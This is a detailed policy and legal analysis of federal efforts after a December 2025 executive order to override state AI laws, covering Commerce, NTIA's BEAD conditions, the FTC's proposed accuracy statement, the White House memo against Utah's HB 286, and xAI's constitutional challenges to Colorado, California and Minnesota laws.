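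Some websites still describe a published list. AI Law Wiki's *News March 11 2026* (2026), for example, reports that the FTC issued its policy statement on March 11 and treats the Commerce assessment as finished. The FTC did not propose its statement until July, so the page is unreliable on the first point and probably on the second. Any claim that Commerce has blacklisted SB 53 should cite a Commerce document.

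The department has given no detailed reason for the delay. Axios noted that agencies had little time to devise novel policies that would survive in court. The list is also politically awkward, because Commerce would have to defend calling SB 53 onerous if it included the law, while California could cite its omission when others attack it. Publishing the list would also give states a specific decision to challenge, which they don't have while the threat remains vague.

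Colorado's 2024 act was the most obvious candidate for the delayed list, but the state's legislature repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before Commerce had published anything about it.

### Broadband money and the conditions on California's grant

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs BEAD, had planned to issue guidance by March 11 on how states could spend the $21 billion left in the program and which states might be ineligible. On March 6 its head, Arielle Roth, postponed the guidance. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that she wanted more time to review comments and hear from state broadband officials.

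Members of a House subcommittee asked Roth about the AI penalty on June 30. According to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), Roth spoke of a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI but said the agency had made "no final decision" on the notice. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress had never made the money depend on whether a state regulates AI. Roth replied only that the result would comply with the law.

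Roth also promised guidance on the remaining money "this summer". On September 3, NTIA announced that some of it would go toward connecting homes and businesses that still had no service but had not been eligible for bidding the year before. The next day, the agency said that additional guidance wasn't coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). The September 3 announcement may weaken the AI penalty, because the order threatens only money for purposes other than building networks. If NTIA counts the new connections as network construction, it will have less money to withhold.

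So far, the delay has affected states both with and without AI laws, which have been waiting for guidance on their share. No state is yet known to have lost BEAD money because it passed an AI law.

California's grant is not such a case, though it can look like one. On August 31 the administration formally offered the state $1.42 billion to connect 270,000 households and businesses. Under a term known as "Condition 50", the state would promise not to enforce certain state laws. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, reports that the promise would last 14 years and cover all of the state's broadband rules, including future ones, for any internet provider that receives funding.

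These rules concern internet service. According to the trade publication Telecompetitor, the condition bars a state from enforcing laws that regulate broadband rates or impose net neutrality or open access on grant recipients. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026) defines a net neutrality rule as one that stops internet providers from practices such as blocking content, slowing traffic or charging for priority. The definition also covers any "general conduct or similar standard" for providers. That phrase is broad, but it would be a stretch to apply it to SB 53, which regulates companies as developers of AI models, or to a law on hiring software.

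The timing also supports this. NTIA included the condition in terms dated November 18, 2025, more than three weeks before Trump signed the order. SB 53 was already in force when Commerce approved California's spending plan in July 2026 and offered the grant in August, and the law did not block either step.

California took the money but disputed the conditions, saying it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules and its rules on carriers of last resort, which must serve everyone in an area. NTIA was not swayed, according to Broadband Breakfast. The episode shows that NTIA is willing to use BEAD grants to suspend state laws and that even a rich state finds it hard to refuse. A similar condition on AI laws would put less money at risk in California, because roughly $440 million of the state's full BEAD allocation of about $1.86 billion is outside the grant.

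More broadly, the order directed every agency to consider attaching AI conditions to its discretionary grants, but it set no deadline. Neither Axios nor WLF reported any result from this instruction.

### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC published its proposal on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. The proposal is the statement that the December order required, and the FTC (2026) cites that order as the source of the instruction. The commissioners approved the proposal 2-0, and the agency took comments until July 31.

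The FTC argues that AI companies have advertised their products as accurate, so customers expect them to aim for accuracy, and a company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal deceives those customers. According to the trade site PPC Land (2026), the statement quotes marketing by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and cites a figure that over 90% of users do not check AI answers further. The FTC objects to deliberate design choices, such as training a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. It does not count a model's ordinary mistakes, or "hallucinations", as deception.

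The FTC says state law can pressure companies to steer their systems in this way, and that obeying a state law is no defense to a charge of deception. Its argument for preemption follows the order's, with Colorado's law as the central example. The FTC objected that the original act made companies avoid outputs that "might lead to disparate impacts", as Steptoe quotes the statement, even where the impact came from a customer's own foreseeable use of the output.

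Colorado had replaced this act by July. The FTC acknowledges in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" the law but says that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the new law may still make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a product. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it was not yet in force when the FTC objected to it.

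The order's theory was that state laws might force models to produce false results, which Colorado's act probably never did. The FTC's proposal requires only an undisclosed goal. This makes it easier to accuse a company of deception but harder to show that a state law conflicts with the FTC Act, because the company can avoid deception by disclosing the goal.

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool in the earlier example stops it from marking down people with career breaks, partly to reduce the gap between men and women. If the vendor then advertises the tool as the most accurate available without mentioning the change, it may have deceived the employer. Explaining the change clearly avoids that deception and still lets the vendor comply with Colorado's law. Steptoe also sees prominent disclosure as a way to meet both requirements.

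Under the FTC's proposal, the disclosure would have to be clear and persistent enough to change what customers expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the proposal gives little guidance on what would qualify. Arnold & Porter suggests that the agency could instead argue that laws like Colorado's obstruct the purpose of the FTC Act by pushing companies into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That argument is more plausible than claiming that companies cannot obey both the state laws and the FTC Act, but no court has ruled on it.

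In a letter, the attorney general of Massachusetts and about twenty others urged the FTC to drop the proposal (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026). They argued that no model is neutral, because developers shape outputs through their choice of training data and later adjustments. Correcting a bias in the data can make a system more accurate. They also doubted that customers expect a system to be accurate even if that means breaking the law, since most people assume that a product they buy is legal.

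The letter's examples are less convincing. It mentions a company that paid $365,000 to settle federal claims that its software automatically rejected older applicants, and another whose AI-generated job advertisements excluded US workers. Both involve openly excluding a group, which hardly anyone defends. The FTC's complaint is about disparate impact, where there can be a real trade-off between equal results and predictive accuracy.

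The attorneys general have a stronger argument about preemption. They point out that the FTC concedes that "the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law", and that only Congress or the courts can decide that a state law is preempted. They cite a 1986 Supreme Court case, *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, on the limits of an agency's power to preempt.

Frontier safety laws are largely outside the proposal. The law firms' accounts of it discuss no state law except Colorado's. Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm, reports that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no issue for the FTC. A frontier developer might describe such changes to a model's behavior in its safety framework. To address hidden steering, the FTC would have companies disclose what their systems are designed to do. This is similar in spirit to SB 53, though the FTC might not consider a framework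 on a website prominent enough.

Section 4 of the order treats compelled disclosure as a possible First Amendment violation, yet the FTC would in effect press companies to describe their models' goals in terms that satisfy a federal agency. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that this compels speech. If that objection succeeded, California's disclosure duties might become more vulnerable too.

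The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on August 31. It is unclear whether the agency has adopted it since.

### A separate FTC statement on disparate impact

In August 2026 the FTC issued a final policy statement on discrimination claims, under a different order. That order, from April 2025, told agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. Under the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, which carries out Trump's order, the agency will no longer bring disparate-impact claims "in any context" or use its power over unfair and deceptive practices against discrimination of any kind. It will still bring cases of intentional discrimination in lending.

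Its main argument is that companies can reliably avoid liability for disparate impact only by balancing their results by race and sex, and that a government that pushes them to do so is itself requiring discrimination. The statement also criticizes statistical "suspect methodologies", including the four-fifths rule. Under that rule, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign of discrimination. The hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.625 would fail that test.

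The August statement does not affect Local Law 144, which relies on the same kind of ratio, because a footnote specifies that the statement "does not preempt federal, state, or local laws". The statement may make state discrimination laws more important, since one federal agency that used to bring such cases has stopped. It also shows that the administration's hostility to disparate impact extends well beyond AI. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by the advocacy group Free Press, treats the two FTC statements as parts of the same attack on civil rights enforcement. On this view, Colorado's act got in the way of a campaign that would have existed without any AI laws. No similar campaign explains the opposition to SB 53.

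### The FCC proceeding

The FCC's task was the part of the order most clearly suited to overriding frontier safety laws, but the FCC had not begun it by late June. WLF described the commission as "in limbo" while it waited for Commerce. The FCC isn't late if Commerce still hasn't published anything.

Discrimination laws may have been the easier target for a federal agency, so this does not show that the administration has decided to spare frontier safety laws. The FTC has regulated deception for decades and could draft a statement about it with two votes and no help from another agency. The FCC has no similar advantage, and its authority over AI models is doubtful.

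### The White House and Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, on January 19, 2026. The bill would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, imposed civil penalties on companies that failed to comply, and protected employees who reported safety concerns. Apart from the child-protection plans, it is similar to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The trade publication PYMNTS compared it to the New York law and reported that the bill had unanimous support in committee.

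On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state and local governments, sent a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate. The memo's single sentence says that the office is "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considers it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gives no reasons and proposes no amendments.

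Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made the memo public three days later. Officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times in the weeks before, urging him to drop the bill and telling him that no changes would make it acceptable, according to the newsletter Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. A parents' group, ParentsRISE!, asked the governor and legislative leaders to move the bill forward anyway. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Fiefia said the bill never came to a vote because of the White House's intervention.

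The memo is better evidence about frontier safety laws than anything in the order. By the time Trump signed the order two months earlier, the White House had removed its criticism of SB 53, and Sacks had promised to fight only the most onerous laws. Yet the White House called HB 286 unfixable, even though a Republican sponsored it and it was only a publishing requirement for a few large developers. The bill imposed no bias audits and did not regulate how companies build their models.

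It seems unlikely that the White House was objecting to the bill's child-protection plans, because both Sacks and the order had made an exception for children's safety. Mintz (2026), a law firm, noted that the memo fits badly with that exception. The bill's sponsor in the state Senate, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns without explaining them, according to the public radio station KUER (2026). National security is a more natural objection to rules for frontier models than to child-protection plans. If the White House had disliked only one half of the bill, it could also have asked Fiefia to delete that half.

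News From The States reported that Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced while the White House blocked HB 286. If the White House opposed HB 286 only because it objects to every new state AI law, it should have tried to stop those bills too. The comparison isn't perfect, because it may have left some of them alone for protecting children.

Utah was also a state where a one-sentence memo could work, because Republicans control the legislature and many of them would rather not defy a Republican president over a technical bill. In California, the same memo would probably have backfired by helping Scott Wiener raise money. Such pressure leaves SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force but makes it harder for Republican states to copy them. That affects both sides' arguments in Congress, because a rule found only in California and New York is easier to portray as a Democratic project.

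### Other states

PPC Land called the Utah memo the first known case of the White House intervening directly with a Republican-led legislature to stop AI regulation. By April, Axios was reporting further interventions in "red states" to change AI bills the White House disliked, but it did not name the states or the bills. Axios described the interventions as an improvised, "whack-a-mole" substitute for a federal policy. Without the names, readers cannot tell whether most of the bills concerned frontier safety, discrimination or something else. Utah's is still the only case with a published document.

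On March 3, more than fifty Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states working on AI bills, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They cited the order's own exceptions to support their request.

The order also failed to stop state legislation in general. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after the order, that states were increasingly regulating AI. Connecticut, for example, passed a comprehensive AI law, and Colorado replaced its discrimination law rather than dropping the issue.

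## Which state AI laws have been challenged in court

Since Trump signed the order in December 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has brought the best-known lawsuits against state AI laws. It has challenged Colorado's discrimination law, a California law on training data and Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to undress people in photographs. The Justice Department joined the Colorado case on xAI's side and filed a more cautious statement in Minnesota.

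As of early December 2026, there is no known lawsuit or federal court filing against SB 53. It is less clear whether anyone has challenged the RAISE Act.

| Law | Kind of law | xAI sued | Justice Department's part | Last known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination law | April 9, 2026 | Joined the case on April 24 | Both sides agreed to pause enforcement; no ruling on the merits by November 16 |
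| California AB 2013 | Training-data disclosure | December 29, 2025 | None before April 2026, unclear since | Judge refused to block the law in March; appeal pending in July |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Ban on "nudify" tools | July 2026 | Statement of interest on August 18 | Judge heard arguments on August 19 and promised to rule soon |

### The Colorado case

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Grok was a high-risk system under the act because customers could use it to screen resumes, process mortgage documents and draft hospital discharge summaries. xAI faced penalties of $20,000 per violation and asked the court to stop Weiser from enforcing the act against it. It could also quote Weiser himself, who had called the law "really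 problematic" the previous August.

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case. It was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, he agreed because xAI had made an equal protection claim, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join such a case if the attorney general certifies that it is of general public importance.

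WLF credits the intervention to the AI Litigation Task Force. The Justice Department (2026) quoted officials from its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions in its announcement but did not mention the task force.

Also on April 24, the parties asked the court to suspend the case. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that they cited the possibility that legislators would replace or amend the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request three days later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. xAI must file its injunction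 request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

The order does not limit the pause to violations by xAI, so it appears to protect every business that the law covers.

Weiser agreed to the pause, and the judge granted it because it would save the parties money and xAI did not object. The order doesn't discuss whether the act is constitutional, and no court has ruled on that since. WLF therefore overstated the result when it called the pause the task force's first win.

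In May the legislature repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The lawsuit may have contributed to the repeal, since nobody had introduced a bill to amend the act when xAI sued, with about a month left in the session. But Governor Polis, Weiser and the act's sponsor had promised in June 2024 to revise it, and the legislature had already delayed it once, so Colorado would probably have weakened the act eventually even without a federal lawsuit.

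*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Weiser's office proposed rules for the new law on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. There is no sign yet of final rules. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, last updated on November 16, shows only one entry after the April pause, a lawyer's withdrawal in October. xAI had not asked for its injunction, and Colorado had not responded to the complaint.

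The pause could therefore continue after the new law takes effect. If Colorado adopted final rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12 to request an injunction. If the court then ruled on April 1, Weiser could never penalize violations from before April 16, even though the law would have been in force since January 1.

### What SB 26-189 kept and dropped

The new law still regulates AI in consequential decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Mills reports that it covers systems that process personal data and "materially influence" such a decision. This seems to answer one of xAI's stronger complaints about the old act. Under that act, a system could count as a substantial factor if it generated any content that someone used as a basis for a decision. xAI gave the example of a judge using an AI system to compile a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' names, law schools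 and grades.

Developers must still give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data categories and known limitations, and deployers must still notify people affected by AI-driven decisions. Mills also lists risk management programs and impact assessments as deployer duties, but the article gets the old act's original start date wrong, so both need checking against the statute.

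The new law appears to omit the general duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Mills describes that duty as part of the old act and does not list it among the new law's requirements. Companies can still be liable for discrimination under Colorado's ordinary civil rights laws, and Arnold & Porter thought AI companies might remain liable when a customer's use of their product discriminates.

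If the duty is gone, Colorado has dropped the part of the act the White House disliked most. xAI would have to rewrite much of its case, because its claims that Colorado forces it to change Grok's answers depend largely on that duty. Its objection to compulsory paperwork would still apply.

### A preemption campaign without a preemption claim

None of the six claims in xAI's complaint is a preemption claim. xAI quotes the December order at length as evidence that state AI laws harm the national interest, but does not argue that the order or any federal statute overrides Colorado's act. It also makes no claim based on the FTC's theory that state laws force companies to deceive their customers. In its announcement, the Justice Department relies only on the Constitution's equal protection clause.

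This is expected, since Congress has passed no general AI statute. It also means that whether frontier safety laws survive in court depends on how well a few constitutional arguments apply to them. Colorado has not had to file a defense, but the act's text and earlier cases suggest what it could have argued.

### Equal protection

A state needs an exceptionally strong reason to treat people differently by race, or to make companies do so. The Justice Department argues that Colorado's act pushed companies to treat people differently by race. Deployers had to look for differences between groups in their systems' results and correct them, even if no court had found the differences unlawful. To be safe, they would adjust their systems until the results were equal across groups. The department also objects that the act exempted some systems designed to increase diversity, and so permitted one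 kind of discrimination while banning another.

In the earlier hiring example, the department fears that the employer would raise women's scores. Colorado could reply that the act covered only *unlawful* impacts and that the employer could instead apply the same rule to all applicants by ignoring career breaks.

The exemption was also narrower than its critics suggest. It covered "expanding" a pool of applicants, customers or participants, for example by advertising a job in more places, and did not mention preferring some applicants over others once they had applied. xAI omits the words about expanding a pool when it first quotes the exemption, but includes them later.

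The equal protection argument is still serious, and accepting it would have consequences far beyond AI. Federal law has recognized disparate-impact claims in employment since 1971. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that the Supreme Court would one day have to decide whether such claims are compatible with equal protection. In 2015 the Court allowed them in housing cases but cautioned against numerical quotas. xAI relies on the Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions, and that decision suggests the current justices may be more receptive to the argument.

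This argument does not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law concerns race, sex or any other protected trait. A weaker version could apply to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to calculate selection rates by race and sex but does not require them to change anything.

The Justice Department would also have no automatic right to join a free-speech or commerce challenge to SB 53, because the right it used in Colorado exists only in equal protection cases. It would need a judge's permission to join, or it could file a statement of its views without becoming a party.

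### Making a model say something else

xAI's first free-speech claim starts from the idea that building a model is a form of expression. A developer chooses training data, rewards some answers over others and writes standing instructions for the model. xAI compares these choices to designing a video game or deciding which posts appear on a social network, both of which the Supreme Court has treated as expressive.

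According to xAI, the Colorado act interfered with these choices by making it change Grok's answers on jobs, loans and housing, and favored one viewpoint by permitting efforts to increase diversity. A law that regulates speech by subject or viewpoint must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. xAI argues that Colorado could not meet this test because existing laws already ban intentional discrimination.

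Colorado could answer that the act regulated decisions about people rather than opinions. Deciding who gets a job interview is conduct, even if the employer puts the decision in words, and ordinary discrimination law has always applied to it. xAI says meeting the duty of care would always involve changing Grok's training data, internal architecture or fine-tuning, but its complaint goes on to mention researchers who reduce bias by changing the instructions given to a model, which needs no retraining. A developer might also have met the duty partly by warning customers about a known problem.

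The case is harder for Colorado because Grok is a general-purpose chatbot rather than a resume-scoring tool. Grok also answers political questions, and a developer that changed the whole model because a customer might use it for hiring could change those answers too.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act hardly raise this problem, because neither specifies which answers a model may give. A safety framework might describe how a company stops its model from helping with a biological weapon, but the company chooses the method. If courts accepted that training a model is protected speech, stricter frontier laws would be more open to legal challenge. For example, SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set much more detailed requirements for developers to meet before training and releasing a model.

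### Making a company describe its risks

xAI's separate claim about disclosure is the most relevant to frontier safety laws. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and xAI argues that this includes a right not to state facts. Colorado made developers describe how they tested for discrimination and what they did to reduce it, partly in documents for customers and partly on their websites.

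Courts do allow some compelled disclosure under an easier test, which comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. The state can usually require a business to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in its commercial speech. Calorie counts and country-of-origin labels have passed on this basis. xAI says its case is different for three reasons:

- The documents do not propose a sale, so they are not commercial speech.
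- Judging the risk of discrimination takes opinion and prediction, so the documents are not purely factual.
- Scholars and politicians disagree about what counts as discrimination, so the subject is controversial.

Colorado would then face strict scrutiny again. xAI argues that the state would fail it because companies and academics already publish much of this information and because Colorado could test the models itself.

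Colorado could reply that the documents describe a product xAI sells. "We tested the model in this way" is a statement of fact, even if people disagree about the best test. The act also left each company free to report its own methods and conclusions.

xAI has made similar arguments against a different disclosure law, and there a judge has reached a preliminary view. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data, with twelve categories of information, for systems released since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). It took effect on January 1, 2026, three days after xAI sued. xAI argues that the law compels speech and also forces it to give up trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains.

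In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while X.AI's case against it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". PPC Land (2026) called the ruling an early sign of how courts may treat constitutional challenges to AI laws. The ruling is encouraging for California, but a challenger with stronger evidence might do better.

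xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, expected a decision before the end of 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It is unclear whether the court has ruled. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in defense of the law by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups.

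Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could affect disclosure laws across the country, even if xAI loses. The judges could reject xAI's request for lack of evidence but still decide that strict scrutiny applies to such laws. Lawfare describes AB 2013 and SB 53 as part of a growing set of transparency measures that share a First Amendment problem.

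### How SB 53 would fare against the disclosure claim

A challenger to SB 53 could reuse much of xAI's claim by replacing "algorithmic discrimination" with "catastrophic risk". A safety framework has to explain how a company decides whether a model is dangerous, which is partly a prediction. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, so a challenger could argue that the subject is controversial.

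xAI's point about voluntary publication would fit too. The big developers' existing safety frameworks make SB 53 cheap to obey, but they also help a challenger argue that the state has no need to compel anyone. California could answer that a company can withdraw a voluntary framework whenever it becomes inconvenient, and that nobody can fine the company for breaking it.

The Ninth Circuit has been receptive to such arguments before. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it sided with X, Musk's social network, against a California law requiring platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same year, it upheld a block on a rule requiring online businesses to assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful content. Like SB 53, both laws required companies to write about risks or contested categories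 that the state had chosen.

California would have good arguments for distinguishing SB 53 from the two earlier laws. Those laws covered how companies handle other people's mostly lawful speech, while SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53's transparency reports accompany the release of a particular model. xAI itself notes that referring to a specific product is one sign of commercial speech, and argues that Colorado's documents didn't do this. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets, which would weaken any Fifth Amendment claim like the one against AB 2013.

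California could also win under strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have, though a challenger would demand evidence that the danger is real. xAI's suggestion that the state run its own tests would work less well for California. Colorado could give test resumes to a public model and compare the results, but testing a public model would not show California how well a company guards its weights or what it does with unreleased models.

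On balance, the duty to publish a framework is the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to a legal challenge, but it would more likely than not survive. Incident reports are safer because they go to a government office and mostly describe events, much like the accident reports that other dangerous industries file. New York's RAISE Act has the same weak point, but Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind courts there, so its defenders could have less binding precedent to overcome.

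### Interstate commerce

xAI also makes two claims about interstate commerce. One is that a state may not directly regulate business that takes place entirely elsewhere. Colorado's act protected any "consumer", which it defined as any Colorado resident, and did not require that person to be in Colorado. xAI imagines a Colorado resident who visits a clinic in another state, where the staff use Grok in a medical decision. xAI could then be liable in Colorado although it built Grok in California and sold it to an out-of-state company.

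Colorado's best answer is that the act applied only to developers doing business in the state. The Supreme Court's language in this area concerns businesses with no connection to the regulating state, and xAI admits that it has many users and business customers in Colorado. A court could also decline to strike down the whole act over the clinic example and leave that question for a case in which it actually happened.

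xAI argues that Colorado was regulating activity outside its borders, and as evidence it lists four major developers headquartered in California (itself, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). The same list would undermine that argument against SB 53, because California would be regulating companies that do much of their work there. New York is in a weaker position than California, but the RAISE Act does require a connection to the state, since it covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

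xAI's other commerce claim uses the *Pike* test, which weighs a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits. xAI says it would have to alter or retrain Grok for the whole country, while the act contained no findings that AI systems were causing discrimination. Colorado could point to the value of fair hiring and lending and say that much of the burden consisted of documents. Courts rarely strike down even-handed laws on this ground, particularly since *National Pork Producers*.

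A *Pike* challenge would be even weaker against frontier safety laws, because a developer can publish one framework for the whole country and SB 53 requires no retraining. xAI compares AI with the internet, railways and highways, which it says need one national set of rules. This part of its argument applies best to frontier safety laws, since it fits a frontier model at least as well as a hiring tool. But it may be the wrong argument to make to a court, because choosing a national set of rules is normally Congress's job.

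### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires or if officials can enforce it arbitrarily. xAI asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes, what makes a report of discrimination "credible" and how much care is "reasonable". It adds that only the attorney general could enforce the act and that the same official could write the rules explaining it.

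Some of these questions are fair, but Colorado had decent answers. Courts have applied a standard of reasonable care in accident cases for well over a century. The word "unlawful" referred to existing discrimination law, and the rules xAI complained about could have made the act clearer.

Frontier safety laws are harder to attack for vagueness because a company can count its training operations and revenue, and it writes the framework it must follow. Some uncertainty remains about incidents, such as whether a model's deception has "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe, or exactly when New York's 72-hour deadline starts. A court could clarify either point without striking down the law.

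### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users create AI nudes from images of people. Constantin (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* that penalties can reach $500,000. According to xAI, a company can be liable even if it neither knew about an image nor intended to allow it. xAI says it already forbids users from making such images without consent, and argues that the law violates the First Amendment.

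xAI asked for an emergency order before the law took effect on August 1, while Minnesota wanted the judge to follow the normal schedule, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) records. The law took effect in August, and Judge Donovan Frank heard arguments about an injunction on August 19.

A day earlier, the Justice Department had filed a "statement of interest", which lets the government give its views without joining the case. The department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Constantin notes that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

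The Minnesota filing is evidence that the campaign targets more than discrimination laws. A ban on fake nudes has nothing to do with hiring or "woke" AI, and it is probably among the most popular state AI laws. But the department did much less in Minnesota than in Colorado, where it became a party and publicly accused the state of spreading a "radical, far left worldview". This suggests that it opposes many kinds of state AI law but puts the most effort into opposing those on discrimination.

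### Why there may be no suit against SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and at least some of the companies it covers have the money and lawyers to challenge it. xAI is almost certainly one of them and has shown it is willing to sue states, but it challenged California over training data instead. This suggests that xAI doesn't consider SB 53 a pressing burden, or that it thinks other laws are easier to beat.

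Companies may strongly oppose SB 53 and still have reasons not to sue. A company that challenges a safety reporting law may look reckless to customers and legislators. The AB 2013 appeal is also a reason to wait, because a Ninth Circuit decision against that law would make a later case against SB 53 cheaper and more likely to succeed. The same reasoning applies to New York, where companies would lose little by waiting because the RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027. They could still sue before that date, as xAI did in Colorado before that state's act took effect.

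The absence of a federal suit is even weaker evidence of what the administration wants. The Justice Department went to court in Colorado and Minnesota after xAI did, so which laws it has challenged partly reflects xAI's choices. WLF notes that the department has a harder time when it sues on its own. The federal government generally cannot sue just to defend a company's right to free speech, and compelled speech is the best argument against SB 53. The department could bring a commerce or preemption claim itself, but those are weaker.

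However, the task force appears not to have tried any of those claims in its first eleven months or looked for a company willing to sue, as it could have done if overturning frontier safety laws were its top priority. This is moderate evidence that SB 53 was not the department's first target. It is only weak evidence about the rest of the administration, since the White House opposed Utah's frontier safety bill without going to court.

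## Which laws companies, investors and politicians ask to have overridden

Critics of the "patchwork" of state AI laws make similar complaints but name different laws. Business groups whose members mostly use AI single out Colorado's discrimination law. AI developers and their investors have concentrated on frontier safety laws, although OpenAI and Anthropic now want Congress to build on those laws before it overrides any of them. Two House Republicans have asked the Commerce Department to list laws of both kinds.

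| Who | Laws named | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | Colorado's 2024 act, California privacy rules, an unnamed New York bill | One federal framework instead of broad state AI laws |
| Governor Polis of Colorado | Colorado's 2024 act | A strong national consumer protection policy that replaces state law |
| Representatives Evans and Langworthy | Colorado's 2024 act, the RAISE Act, Local Law 144 | All three on Commerce's list |
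| Leading the Future, a super PAC | The RAISE Act | A national rulebook that overrides state laws |
| OpenAI | SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | States to copy these laws until Congress sets a national standard |
| Anthropic | Frontier safety laws in general | No override without a strong federal law, and then only of what that law covers |
| xAI | Colorado's 2024 act, California's AB 2013, Minnesota's "nudify" ban | Courts to block them |

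### Why companies object to different laws

Colorado's 2024 act would have covered thousands of businesses, few of which could justify hiring a lobbyist over it. These businesses rely on trade groups, which need arguments that apply to both coffee shops and hospitals, such as lost jobs and confusing paperwork.

The few companies that have to follow SB 53's main rules can lobby for themselves, and they have less to complain about. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do had become law. Such a law may help a developer by forcing a less careful competitor to write a safety framework.

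Most startups that venture capital firms fund earn far less than $500 million a year, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act place almost no burden on those startups today. The firms may still object because a legislature can lower the threshold or add duties later. Some also own part of OpenAI, which already has to comply.

Fewer state laws regulate AI developers or deployers than critics of the state "patchwork" suggest. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) counted 276 state laws related to AI from 2023 through 2025. Only 33, in 12 states, specifically regulated developers or deployers. Many of the others funded research or training, or banned deepfakes.

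### Groups for businesses that use AI

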